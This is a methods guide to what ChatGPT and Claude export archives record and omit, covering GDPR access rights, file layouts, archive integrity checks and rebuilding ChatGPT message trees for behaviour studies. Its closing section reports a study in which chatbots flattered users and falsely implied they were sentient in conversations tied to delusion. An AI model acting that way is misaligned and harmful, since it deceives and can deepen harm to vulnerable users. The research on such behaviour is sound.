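# What ChatGPT and Claude export files record and omit for research on model behaviour

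## What a chat export is and what a study of model behaviour needs from it

A chat export is the archive of account data that a chatbot provider gives a user on request. OpenAI produces one for ChatGPT and Anthropic one for Claude, usually as a ZIP file with the conversations in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. An archive can hold several years of one person's chats, so researchers have begun to ask people to request their archives and share them, a method called data donation. Some of these researchers study the users, while others study whether the chatbot flatters, refuses, invents sources or searches the web, and whether it does so more than it did a year ago. Researchers need more than the chatbot's words to draw conclusions about it, because different models under different instructions can produce the same words. The archive holds only part of the information needed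 to identify the model and instructions behind a reply.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic offer an export

European law is a large part of the reason these exports exist. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to access the personal data a company processes about them, and paragraph 3 entitles them to a copy. Article 20 adds a right to portability, which lets people take the data they have provided to another service in a structured, machine-readable format. OpenAI's help page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* described two export routes in late 2026: a button in the settings and a "Privacy Portal" that also handles other privacy rights. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic is developing automated data export feature for Claude*, a trade report from before the feature's release, gives GDPR compliance as the feature's aim, though this is the outlet's reading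 and not a statement by Anthropic.

Users also want a backup, but the export is a poor one. OpenAI warns that it cannot restore chats the user has deleted. According to its *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, uploading the file to a new account does not restore custom instructions or memories. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* states that users cannot import the archive into another personal account.

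Neither purpose requires a research log. Someone who wants to see or keep their chats doesn't need to know the exact model version behind each reply, and it is far from clear that a provider's instructions to its model count as the user's personal data. Article 20 is narrower still, because it covers only data the person provided. That clearly includes the user's prompts, but whether it includes the chatbot's replies is debatable.

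People can use ChatGPT's export button even where the GDPR does not apply. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) collected histories under Article 15 of the GDPR, yet about half of its 300 donors lived in the United States, where the regulation would not normally govern a resident's dealings with an American company. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan used ChatGPT's built-in export.

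The law matters more when a donor asks for data that the export button leaves out, and the law on such requests has been changing. In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* that a company may refuse an access request whose sole purpose is to claim compensation later. The company bears a high burden of proof, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CJEU: First Request for Access May Be Rejected as Abusive Under GDPR*, and a person who donates data to a study is not seeking compensation. The Digital Omnibus, a European Commission proposal, could affect research more directly. Mondaq's *Digital Package on Simplification* quotes draft wording that would let companies reject or charge for requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Research is such a purpose, though the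 draft still requires abuse. A critique on Verfassungsblog (2025) lists researchers among the people who rely on the right of access, and an opinion summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard asked lawmakers to make abusive intention the test instead.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | One chat thread, with its own identifier and title | A thread called "Lisbon trip" that a user starts in March and reopens in June |
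| Message | One entry in a conversation, with a sender role, content and metadata | The user's question "Is it warm there in May?" |
| Turn | One user message together with the reply to it | That question and ChatGPT's answer |
| Model slug | The short model name that an export holds for a message | `gpt-4o` |
| Snapshot | One fixed set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) | The weights that answer as `gpt-4o` this month; a retrained set may answer under the same slug next month |
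| Router | The provider's software that chooses which model answers a message | A greeting goes to a fast model, a request for a proof to a slower one |
| System prompt | Instructions that the provider puts before the conversation and that the user normally does not see | "Search the web when a question concerns recent events" |
| Memory | Information about the user that the service stores or retrieves from earlier chats and gives to the model | A note that the user is vegetarian |
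| A/B test | An experiment in which the provider gives different users different versions of the product | For two weeks, half of the users get a system prompt that asks for shorter replies |

Published studies use some of these words differently. Karnam and colleagues define a turn as a pair of prompt and reply, whereas Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, also write of "user turns" and "LLM turns", so it is worth checking the definition before comparing turn counts across datasets. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* equates a conversation with a single session, which can mislead. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, donors' conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average from first message to last, with a spread of about 199 hours, so some threads must have stayed open for more than a week, during which the model behind them can change.

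### What determines one reply

When a user presses send, the product's software assembles one long input for the model. It contains, roughly in this order, the system prompt, the user's standing instructions, whatever the memory feature supplies, as many earlier turns as fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the new message. A router may choose which model receives the input. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, and the software typically draws each fragment at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can produce different replies. If the model calls a tool such as web search, the software adds the result to the input and the model continues. Safety filters may then block the reply.

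*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, lists much the same context for reading chatbot logs: the system prompt, safety filters, the context window and the conversation history that the model received at each turn. It also lists whether users knew they were being recorded.

What is known about how much of this an export contains comes mostly from people who have examined the files. Portable AI Memory, a project for moving chatbot data between services, describes the fields as of February 2026 in *OpenAI / ChatGPT* and *Anthropic / Claude*, and checked the Claude description against a real export of 90 conversations. *ChatGPT Export Format*, a developer's notes, describes an export from early 2026. The table combines these sources with the providers' help pages. "Absent"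 means that none of them lists such a field, but a real file may well have fields that nobody has documented.

| What shapes the reply | ChatGPT export | Claude export |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Partly recorded: a slug on a message, where present, but no snapshot | Absent |
| Model settings and safety filters | Absent | Absent |
| System prompt | Absent as a readable text, although some messages have the role "system" | Absent |
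| The user's own instructions | Partly recorded: hidden messages can hold them | Partly recorded: one instruction text per project |
| Memory | Partly recorded: traces of what the service saved | Partly recorded: the memory text in the archive, without earlier versions |
| Earlier turns | Recorded | Recorded |
| Which earlier turns still fitted in the context window | Absent | Absent |
| Tool results | Partly recorded: tool messages and many search results | Partly recorded: tool calls and results, but not the original files a user uploaded |
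| Chance | Absent: no random seed | Absent: no random seed |

The top row matters most for comparing models. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks down citation habits by model, using exports donated by users of four chatbots. It lists twelve model slugs for ChatGPT, from `text-davinci-002-render-sha` to `gpt-5-2-thinking`, but only a dash for Claude, without explanation. The dash is consistent with the February 2026 description, which has no model field for Claude. It is also consistent with the June 2026 code of pond, an import program that took text, reasoning, tool calls and timestamps from Claude archives but no model name.

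Information that is "partly recorded" can also be undated. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,050 memory updates through ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. This was possible because each update left a message from an internal tool called `bio` at the point in the chat where it happened. The memory text in a Claude archive doesn't show when each update happened, so it may include facts added long after the reply being studied. Researchers can only guess which of those facts were in memory during a chat from the previous year.

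### Why researchers want exports anyway

Chat exports appeal to researchers because they record ordinary use over a long time. The alternative is for researchers to run a chatbot themselves. The best-known dataset collected this way is WildChat, whose operators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for consent to share the logs. The operators called the models themselves, so they could log which one answered. But their users were on a third-party site, without ChatGPT's own system prompt and memory, and few of them stayed. By Karnam and colleagues' count, nearly 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users had a single conversation, and only 837 had the minimum of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity that the team required of its own donors. A random sample of 300 of those 837 had been active for 333 days on average, compared with 714 days for the donors.

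WildChat's users also knew from the start that others would read their chats, and people who know this may write differently. Donors mostly wrote their messages before any researcher had asked for them. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because donors can delete embarrassing chats before requesting the archive, and people who decline to donate may use chatbots for quite different things. Even so, the method is spreading. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on a pool of 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories.

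Publicly shared links are another source of chats that users wrote without researchers in mind. To build the ShareChat dataset, Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for share links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, opened the pages with an automated browser and saved what they displayed. The dataset has 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, but only 946 come from Claude. The pages keep some details that a plain-text log would lose, such as Claude's visible reasoning. They show a model version for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini but not for Claude, the same gap as in the exports.

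ShareChat has no count of users for ChatGPT and Claude, so nobody can follow one user across months, and it contains only conversations that somebody chose to make public. That choice probably shapes the content. Using the same OpenAI moderation tool, Yan and colleagues flagged 2.9% of user turns in ShareChat as toxic, while WildChat reported 6.05% for its own user turns. People may publish only chats they are not ashamed of, or a free and anonymous service may attract users who write more toxic messages; the two percentages cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a rate measured in one collection does not carry over to the other, or to donated histories.

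Outsiders can rarely check results based on donated histories, a drawback that both public datasets avoid. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that the life events in a multi-year history can identify someone even after names are removed. They offer other academics a limited subset under a data-use agreement. Amani and colleagues released mock data in place of the real conversations, and Karnam and colleagues will delete the conversations donated to them within three years of finishing the research.

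### From a text to a claim about a model

The most basic claim an export can support is that a certain text appeared, for example that the assistant told a user on a certain day to stop taking a medicine. To support that claim, a researcher needs the conversation and some confidence that nobody has altered it. The file is ordinary JSON, which a donor could edit, and none of the format descriptions mentions a signature to check it against.

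A claim about the product needs more evidence. To show that ChatGPT, as this person used it in 2025, tended to agree with them, a researcher needs many conversations and some idea of which ones are missing. The researcher doesn't need to separate the model from its system prompt or memory, because all of them are parts of the product. For many purposes, this is the claim worth making. Yan and colleagues stress that people deal with a specific product and never with a generic model. A user who got bad advice got it from the model, system prompt and memory working together.

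Attribution is the step from a behaviour to its cause. To attribute a behaviour to the model, a researcher has to rule out every other row of the table. An experiment by Amani and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They sent the same 1,000 user prompts to three OpenAI models through the API, the interface for programmers, and counted how many prompts led to a web search. They first gave each model the web-search instructions from its own system prompt, which they took from a public collection of reverse-engineered prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini for 417 and o4-mini for 634. Then they swapped the instructions. With those of GPT-5.3-chat, o4-mini searched for only 478 prompts, about a quarter fewer than with its own.

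The models still differed a great deal after the swap, and Amani and colleagues conclude that the model's own tendency dominates. This makes it easier to attribute this one behaviour to the model, at least for the three models tested, but it took a controlled experiment to find out. Someone who saw only donated chats, and noticed that searches became rarer when one model replaced another, could not have said how much of the change came from new instructions.

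The same paper has a starker case, although it does not draw this comparison itself. In the donated histories, about 6% of ChatGPT turns involved a web search and under 3% of Claude turns did (42,273 of 690,754 and 1,696 of 64,354). The order was reversed when the 1,000 prompts were run through the API, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825 and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. The two settings differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The donated chats span several years and many models, the users of the two products asked different things, and half of the 1,000 prompts had already triggered a search in ChatGPT. Still, a researcher who ranked the two companies' models by search frequency from the donated chats alone would have put ChatGPT's first, and could not have determined from the files which of these differences was responsible.

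## Getting the archive and listing its files

For both products, the user requests the archive and waits for a message with a download link, which expires after about a day. A donor can complete these steps without seeing an error and still end up with only part of the archive, so researchers should check each file before analysing it.

### Requesting a ChatGPT archive

As of 2 December 2026, OpenAI offers the export under "Data controls" in ChatGPT's settings, on the web and in the mobile apps, though some organisation accounts don't have the option. After the user confirms the request, ChatGPT sends a download link by email or text message when the archive is ready, which can take up to seven days. The link expires 24 hours after the user receives it and works only while they are signed in to the account that made the request. A donor who misses the deadline has to request the export again,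 which can delay a study by another week.

Many people wait less than that. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation with a tool for chat statistics, told users to expect the link within minutes or hours. *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, a guide on OpenAI's forum based on an archive dated 2 September 2026, reports a wait of three to four days. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives an average response time of under 72 hours for the 1.6 million access requests the company received worldwide in 2024, but does not separate the two routes.

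The other route is the Privacy Portal, a web form where the user chooses "Download my data". Its links have their own expiry time, which is given in the notification. OpenAI recommends the Portal to people who cannot sign in to ChatGPT. By 2 December it also recommended the Portal to personal users whose settings archive won't unpack, which its help page had not done on 17 November. The Portal can fail too. In *Data export not visible and privacy.chatgpt.com keeps cancelling my DL reqs*, F0rkster describes three consecutive requests that were each cancelled within a day.

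OpenAI has not documented whether the two routes return the same files. The Portal archive probably includes the conversations, since the Portal is recommended as a replacement for a broken archive, but the other contents could differ. The published file lists used below describe archives requested through the settings. Until somebody requests both archives for one account on the same day and compares them, a study should have all its donors use the same route and note any exceptions.

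### Requesting a Claude archive

Claude's "Export data" button is in the privacy settings of the web and desktop apps. As of 27 November 2026, the mobile apps do not have it. Anthropic says only that the download link arrives by email after "a small delay". The link expires 24 hours after it is created and may work only once, so a donor who opens it on a phone may be unable to use it again.

Donors may also have to choose what period the export covers. Guideflow's *How to export chats from the past 30 days in Claude.ai*, a walkthrough from March 2026, selects a "30 days" option in the export dialog. *Claude Data File Retro*, instructions from August 2026 by the data-collection firm Measure Protocol, asks participants to select "All". Anthropic's help page does not mention the choice. A donor who picks 30 days will send a valid archive that lacks most of their history.

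Users with large accounts can get several ZIP files. According to *See everything Claude remembers about you*, a November 2026 page by the software vendor MemoryPlugin, these users first receive a manifest that lists a link to each ZIP, and each link works only once. Anthropic confirms part of this in its November 2026 instructions for importing chats into Claude Desktop, where it asks users with more than one ZIP from their export to select them all together. Neither company says how large an export must be before it is split. Donors should keep the manifest and send it with the ZIPs, because it shows how many there should be.

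### The files in a ChatGPT archive

OpenAI promises little about what an export contains. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*, as of October 2026, lists conversation files, the files and other assets used in conversations, and "account and conversation metadata". OpenAI's *Data Export*, a short page from June 2026, adds a file about shared links. Most other details come from descriptions by people outside OpenAI.

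| File | What it holds | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| `conversations.json`, or numbered files such as `conversations-000.json` | The conversations and their messages | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| `export_manifest.json` | The path and size in bytes of each exported file | *ChatGPT Export Format*, early 2026 |
| `user.json` | Account identifier, email address, phone number, birth year, subscription | *ChatGPT Export Format*, early 2026 |
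| `user_settings.json` | Settings, including whether the user allows training on their chats | *ChatGPT Export Format*, early 2026 |
| `message_feedback.json` | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Portable AI Memory, February 2026 |
| `shared_conversations` (`.json` in the February list) | For each shared link: its identifier, the conversation's identifier and title, and whether the link is anonymous | OpenAI, June 2026 |
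| `tool_messages.json` | Responses from tools | Portable AI Memory, February 2026 |
| Uploaded and generated files | Images, audio and documents, some with the uninformative ending `.dat` | OpenAI, October 2026; *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats*, September 2026 |
| `index.html` | A viewer for the archive that runs in the browser | OpenAI, December 2026 |
| CSV files | "Other data", which included billing records in June 2026 | OpenAI, December 2026; Epoch AI, June 2026 |
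| Codex data | Data from OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own tab in the viewer; file names undocumented | OpenAI, December 2026 |

No single archive is known to contain everything in this table. Portable AI Memory's list from February 2026 omits the manifest, and *ChatGPT Export Format* omits `tool_messages.json`. The two may describe exports from different weeks or different kinds of account. Marty says in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* that numbered conversation files first appeared in mid-February 2026, so the format was changing that month.

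The files' location is also uncertain. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that current exports kept the conversations in `personal/conversations/`, while *ChatGPT Export Format* puts them at the top level of the archive. A program should therefore look for the conversation files by name in every folder, as the script in *How to Download All of Your ChatGPT Chats* does.

The viewer is the newest item. The archive of 2 September 2026 still had an older page called `chat.html`, but by 17 November OpenAI's help page described `index.html` instead. None of the file lists by outsiders comes from an archive with the new viewer, so it is unclear whether such an archive still has an `export_manifest.json`. The viewer helps researchers by including OpenAI's explanations of the files. In 2025 a forum user complained, in *ChatGPT Export Data organization has changed ... again, with no documentation*, of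 having to open `.dat` files in a text editor to tell pictures from sound. The explanations could change with the format, so it is worth saving a copy of them with each archive.

`user_settings.json` describes the account around the time of the export. It lists the last model used on each device, which doesn't identify the model that answered a message two years earlier.

### The files in a Claude archive

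Portable AI Memory found four files in the Claude archive it opened in February 2026. `conversations.json` holds the chats, and `users.json` holds the account's identifier, full name, email address and phone number. `projects.json` holds a name, a description, the instruction text and a `docs` field for each of the user's projects, which are workspaces that group chats under shared instructions. `memories.json` holds what Claude has stored about the user.

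Anthropic's help pages from 27 November 2026 list conversations, projects, memory and account data as part of the export, which fits these four files. They also list any voice recordings the user has shared with Anthropic and, with some exceptions, saved monthly recaps. No outside description mentions a file for either. Those files may be newer than the descriptions, or the people who opened the archives may have had no recordings or recaps.

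The name of the `docs` field suggests that it holds the documents a user adds to a project, but Anthropic states that a member's own export never includes the contents of files uploaded to a project. The field might hold only the documents' names, or text that the user typed in rather than uploaded, or the policy might be newer than the February archive. Researchers who need to know what Claude could read in a project should look inside the field before relying on its name or Anthropic's statement.

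### A first check on an invented archive

Suppose a donor requests a ChatGPT archive on 14 April 2026, downloads it two days later and passes it on. Before opening it, the researcher records the date of the request, the route and the size of the ZIP in bytes, and computes a checksum, a short string that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. SHA-256 is a common choice. The researcher then puts the original in read-only storage and works only from a copy. The checksum can later show that the file is the one the researcher received, but not whether the donor changed it beforehand.

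The next step is to test the ZIP itself. A ZIP keeps its table of contents at the end, so a download that stops early lacks it. A user reported this problem in June 2026 in *ChatGPT data export ZIP downloads are incomplete/corrupted and cannot be extracted*. Three downloads of one export came to 2,487,058,432, 2,486,419,456 and 1,958,739,968 bytes. The first two had looked successful in the browser, but the command `unzip -t` reported a missing table of contents in all three. One unpacking program still extracted some files before failing at a particular `.dat` file. A donor trying to help could pack the files recovered this way into a new ZIP and send that, and it would pass the test despite being incomplete.

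The remaining counts are meant to catch such cases. The table gives them for three versions of the invented archive: the complete archive, one that was cut off during the download and then repacked by the donor, and one whose donor overlooked `conversations-002.json`, one of the four conversation files, when repacking it. An "asset" is an uploaded or generated file.

| Check | Complete | Cut off, then repacked | One conversation file overlooked |
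|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the ZIP received | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Files listed in the manifest | 318 | 318 | 318 |
| Files present at the listed size | 318 | 240 | 317 |
| Conversations | 346 | 346 | 246 |
| Messages | 9,812 | 9,812 | 7,182 |
| Earliest and latest message | 3 March 2023, 14 April 2026 | Same | Same |
| Unreadable records | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Assets that messages refer to | 315 | 315 | 245 |
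| Of these, missing or cut short | 6 | 84 | 4 |
| Assets that no message refers to | 0 | 0 | 68 |

Comparing the files with the manifest reveals both faults. The comparison has to include sizes as well as names, because one picture in the cut-off archive is present but incomplete. The conversations in that archive are intact, so researchers could still use it to study the chatbot's wording, but not how it describes pictures. A cut inside a conversation file would have done more damage, because an ordinary JSON reader rejects a file that stops partway through, and all the conversations in it would have been missing from the count.

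The export's first and last dates would not show that a file had been overlooked, because that file held 100 of the 346 conversations but neither the oldest nor the newest message. None of the descriptions confirms that ChatGPT fills the numbered files in date order, but if it does, the missing conversations would all come from one period of the donor's history. A researcher could then mistake the gap for a pause in use, or mistake the difference between the chats before and after it for a sudden change in the chatbot. Counting messages per month would at least show the gap.

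Without a manifest, the jump from `001` to `003` would still show that a file is missing. If the last file were missing instead, the numbering would have no gap, and the best clue would be the 68 assets that no message refers to. These belong to the lost conversations, although a complete archive may also contain a few unreferenced assets. The ratings and shared-link records also contain conversation identifiers, and an identifier with no matching conversation suggests that a file is missing. It isn't proof, because the user may have deleted the conversation, and OpenAI does not document whether that also deletes the rating or link record.

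A few missing assets and unreadable records are no reason to reject an archive. *ChatGPT Export Format* accompanies a converter that logs a warning for each asset it cannot find and carries on. According to the companion page *Data Models*, the converter also accepts messages whose content type it does not recognise. These messages count as readable even though the converter has not interpreted them, so they are worth counting separately. A sudden rise in that count probably means that OpenAI has introduced a new kind of message.

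The same counts work for Claude, but its four files include no manifest to compare them against. If the download comes in several parts, a missing ZIP can be noticed only by comparing the number of ZIPs with the number of links. The earliest date is more useful here. If it falls about 30 days before the request and the donor has used Claude for years, they probably chose the short period. Conversations should be counted by identifier rather than by title, since 225 of the 1,488 conversations in the export behind pond's June 2026 code had an empty title. The program skips conversations without any messages, so its total can be lower than the number of entries in the file even when nothing has gone wrong.

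## Rebuilding a ChatGPT conversation from its message tree

ChatGPT lets users edit an earlier message or ask for another reply. Either action starts a branch, an alternative continuation of the conversation. The app shows only one branch at a time, but the export includes the others too. Each exported conversation is therefore a message tree, in which each message points to the one before it and may have several alternatives after it. Researchers have to decide which branches to read before counting anything, and in a short conversation that decision alone can change the measured rate of a behaviour from zero to a half.

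### The fields that make up the tree

Every conversation has a `mapping` field, which lists its nodes by identifier. A node is one entry in the tree and holds either a message or an empty placeholder. The invented fragment below shows the first three nodes of an eleven-node conversation, with some fields left out.

```json
{
  "title": "Lisbon trip",
  "create_time": 1772530200.0,
  "update_time": 1781307600.0,
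  "current_node": "a2b",
  "mapping": {
    "root": {
      "id": "root", "parent": null, "children": ["h1"],
      "message": null
    },
    "h1": {
      "id": "h1", "parent": "root", "children": ["u1"],
      "message": {
        "author": {"role": "system"},
        "create_time": null, "update_time": null,
        "content": {"content_type": "text", "parts": [""]},
        "weight": 0.0
      }
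    },
    "u1": {
      "id": "u1", "parent": "h1", "children": ["a1a", "a1b"],
      "message": {
        "author": {"role": "user"},
        "create_time": 1772530200.5, "update_time": null,
        "content": {"content_type": "text",
                    "parts": ["Is Lisbon warm in May?"]},
        "weight": 1.0
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`id` identifies the node, `parent` gives the `id` of the node before it, and `children` lists the nodes directly after it. The user's question has two children because the user asked for a second reply. `message` holds the sender's role, the content and the times. `current_node` marks the end of the branch the conversation is on.

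According to *Data Models*, as of early 2026 each conversation has exactly one root, whose `parent` and `message` are both null. A program should identify the root by its null parent, not by the name or style of its identifier. *ChatGPT Message Info*, a browser script from February 2026 that reads the app's live data, refers to a root called `client-created-root`, while other nodes have long random identifiers. The `parent` field holds at most one parent, so the structure is a tree. *ChatGPT Export Format* calls it a directed acyclic graph, a term that would also allow a node to have several parents.

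One question and its answer can take up more than two nodes. In *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*, a forum thread from 2024, a user who wanted to match generated images with the requests that produced them had to go back several nodes from each image. The sample node in that thread also has a `parent_id` in its message metadata, and its placeholder value differs from the one in the node's own `parent`. Nobody in the thread explains the difference, so it is safer to build the tree from `parent`.

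### What the timestamps mark

`create_time` and `update_time` count seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. The conversation and each message have their own pair of times. In the fragment, the conversation began at 09:30 on 3 March 2026 and last changed at 23:40 on 12 June. Dating every reply by the conversation's `create_time` would place the June replies in March, when a different model may have been in use. Using each message's own `create_time` avoids this error.

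Time zones can shift the date as well. The June time above is already 00:40 on 13 June in Lisbon. Portable AI Memory converts timestamps to UTC, whereas a Python script in the forum thread announcing Marty's converter uses the time zone of the computer it runs on. Two researchers could assign the same message to different days, or even different months. None of the format descriptions lists a field for the donor's time zone, so researchers need to get it from the donor to support claims about late-night use.

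OpenAI does not document whether a reply's `create_time` marks when ChatGPT started writing or when it finished, so the interval between a question and its reply is a poor measure of how long the model took. No field records when the user read the reply. It is also unclear whether renaming a conversation changes its `update_time`.

*Data Models* allows null for a message's `create_time` and a conversation's `update_time`. The root has no message, so it has no message time. In the sample from 2024, a completed tool message has a `create_time` but a null `update_time`, so a null `update_time` doesn't mean that a message is unfinished. If a message has no `create_time`, the nearest dated messages before and after it on the same branch give a range, which is better than copying the conversation's date. The Python script in Marty's thread skips every conversation whose `update_time` is null, without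 a warning. Comparing the number of conversations before and after running it shows how many were skipped.

### From the tree to a transcript

The active path is the line of messages from the start to the last selected message, roughly what the app shows. To rebuild it:

1. Load all the conversation files and find the conversation's `current_node`.
2. Put that node in a list, then move to its `parent` and add that node too. Continue until you reach the root.
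3. Reverse the list, so that it runs from the root to the last message.
4. Mark the hidden nodes and set them aside in a separate column or list, but do not delete them.
5. Keep the nodes outside the path as well, each with its `parent` and a label that it is off the path.

Reversing the list is safer than sorting it. Some messages have no timestamp to sort by, and a PowerShell version of the script in Marty's thread sorts the messages in descending order without naming a field, which may not restore the order of the conversation.

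A hidden node is one that the app does not display, such as an instruction or a tool message. *Data Models* identifies these nodes by a `weight` of 0.0. A developer mentions another marker, the metadata flag `is_visually_hidden_from_conversation`, in *Widget-originated ui/message now renders full message text in transcript (previously hidden)*. The developer's app had been sending long background texts to ChatGPT as hidden user messages, until a change in ChatGPT's interface made them visible to the user. Because different versions of ChatGPT have hidden different messages, a flag in the file is only approximate evidence of what a donor saw.

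Hidden nodes matter because the model may have read them, and they can contain instructions or memories that explain a reply. A program also needs them to walk the tree. If it deletes `h1` first, the parent of `u1` no longer exists and the walk stops early.

Scripts for reading old chats often discard visible messages too. The Python script keeps only messages of the type `text`, and only the first part of each. When a user sends a photograph with a question, ChatGPT stores the two together under the type `multimodal_text`, so the script drops the question but keeps the reply. A rater reading the transcript might conclude that the chatbot had changed the subject.

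### When `current_node` is missing or the tree is broken

*Data Models* treats `current_node` as a field that every conversation has, but researchers have prepared for files without one. When the field is missing, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, choose the deepest leaf, which is the node without children that is the most steps from the root. *Chat Import Schema*, the documentation of an import program, instead describes following the last child wherever the tree divides. This leads to the newest alternative at each point if ChatGPT lists children in the order it created them, but OpenAI does not document the order.

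The two rules can give different results, and either can fail to match what the user did. A long branch that the user abandoned will often be the deepest, and a user may leave the newest alternative to continue an older branch. A cautious program would find the deepest leaf, the leaf reached by the last-child rule, and the leaf with the latest `create_time`. It would accept the result if all three are the same node and otherwise flag the conversation for manual review.

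An orphan is a node whose parent is missing from `mapping`. If it lies on the active path, the transcript loses its beginning. Of two Python scripts in Marty's thread, one stops with an error at the gap, and the other treats the gap as the start of the conversation and returns the rest as if it were complete. A script can detect orphans by checking that every walk up through the parents ends at the root, and that a walk down from the root through `children` reaches every node in `mapping`. A cycle, a chain of parents that leads back to itself, would keep either script running forever. The format does not allow cycles, but a damaged or edited file could contain one, and a program can detect it by recording which nodes it has visited.

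Duplicates mostly arise between conversations. Two exports donated by the same person a year apart will share many conversations. If an export has numbered conversation files, a program should load all of them before checking for repeated conversation identifiers. ChatGPT's "Branch in new chat" command also creates a separate conversation. Metodi_Metodiev, in *Creating an optional conversation tree visualization*, asked OpenAI for a diagram that links such chats to the message they started from. OpenAI does not document whether the new chat repeats the earlier messages in the export, or whether they keep their identifiers. A check for repeated message identifiers would catch copies that keep them, and a check for identical text with an identical `create_time` would also catch copies that have new identifiers but the original time. Text alone is not enough, because two separate replies can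 both be "Yes".

### One tree, three rates

The fragment above comes from the tree below. The user asked a question (U1), received a reply (A1a) and requested another (A1b). The user then asked a follow-up (U2a), read the reply (A2a) and edited the follow-up into a new version (U2b). This time ChatGPT used a tool before replying (A2b).

```
root
└── hidden system node
    └── U1
        ├── A1a
        └── A1b
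            ├── U2a
            │   └── A2a
            └── U2b
                └── tool call
                    └── tool result
                        └── A2b   <- current_node
```

The walk from A2b back to the root passes through eight of the eleven nodes: A2b, the tool result, the tool call, U2b, A1b, U1, the hidden system node and the root. The other three are A1a, U2a and A2a. The active path includes two of the four visible replies. Suppose a rater judges that A1a and A2a flatter the user and that A1b and A2b do not.

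| Way of reading the tree | Replies counted | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Active path | A1b, A2b | 0 of 2 |
| Every distinct reply | A1a, A1b, A2a, A2b | 2 of 4 |
| Every path from the root to a leaf | A1a, A1b, A2a, A1b, A2b | 2 of 5 |

The active path is the right choice for studying what the user carried forward. This user continued from A1b and ended with A2b, so the active path contains no flattering reply. To study what the model produced, a researcher should count every distinct reply once, because the user, not the model, decided which replies stayed. A study of how replies affect people may also need some of the discarded ones, since the user probably read A1a before asking for another.

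Reading every path from the root to a leaf is a bad way to count messages because it repeats the messages that paths share. It counts A1b twice, on the paths to A2a and A2b, and U1 three times. The error grows with the length of the conversation. If a user regenerates only the last of 100 replies, this method counts the 99 earlier ones twice.

A rater still has to see each distinct reply in its own context. To judge A2a, the rater needs U1, A1b and U2a, but not U2b, which did not exist when ChatGPT wrote A2a. Sorting all eleven nodes by time would mix the branches into a conversation that never took place, in which ChatGPT answers the same question twice in a row and the user then repeats a follow-up.

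Counting every reply also gives more weight to questions that the user retried. Someone who regenerates a reply nine times contributes ten replies to a single question. Researchers can correct for this by first averaging the replies to each user message and then averaging across messages. Even then, the discarded replies are not a random sample, because people may well regenerate when they dislike a reply.

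The deepest-leaf rule can also select the wrong branch in this tree. If `current_node` were missing and the user had gone back to A2a, the rule would still select A2b. Both branches contain two questions and two replies, but the tool call and its result make the A2b branch two nodes deeper. The rule thus favours branches in which ChatGPT used tools, so it can inflate estimates of how often ChatGPT uses them.

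### A study of delusional conversations that kept one branch

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, faced this choice with conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Participants came through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, the Human Line Project (a non-profit for people whom chatbots have harmed emotionally), and referrals from journalists. The sample has 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The team excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study can describe what happened in such conversations but not how common they are among ChatGPT users.

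The team read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did in them, and reduced these to 28. The codes fall into five groups: sycophancy, relationships, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. One code marks messages in which the chatbot implies that it is conscious. The team then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. They applied most codes at a score of 7 or higher, but required at least 9 for the harm codes and a few others.

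To test these labels, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, with three raters per message. The raters' agreement was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini's agreement with the majority of raters was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two sets of labels. Gemini missed few cases but assigned too many labels, and the majority rejected 116 of the 299 it assigned.

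These averages combine very different values. Agreement with the raters was 0.886 for claims of sentience and 0.898 for the chatbot's romantic interest, but only 0.237 for "grand significance" (messages that present the user or the topic as historic or cosmic) and 0.028 for platonic affection. The finding that chatbots ascribed grand significance in 37.5% of their messages is therefore much less reliable than the finding that they misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Even the high agreement values are uncertain, because there were only 20 messages per code.

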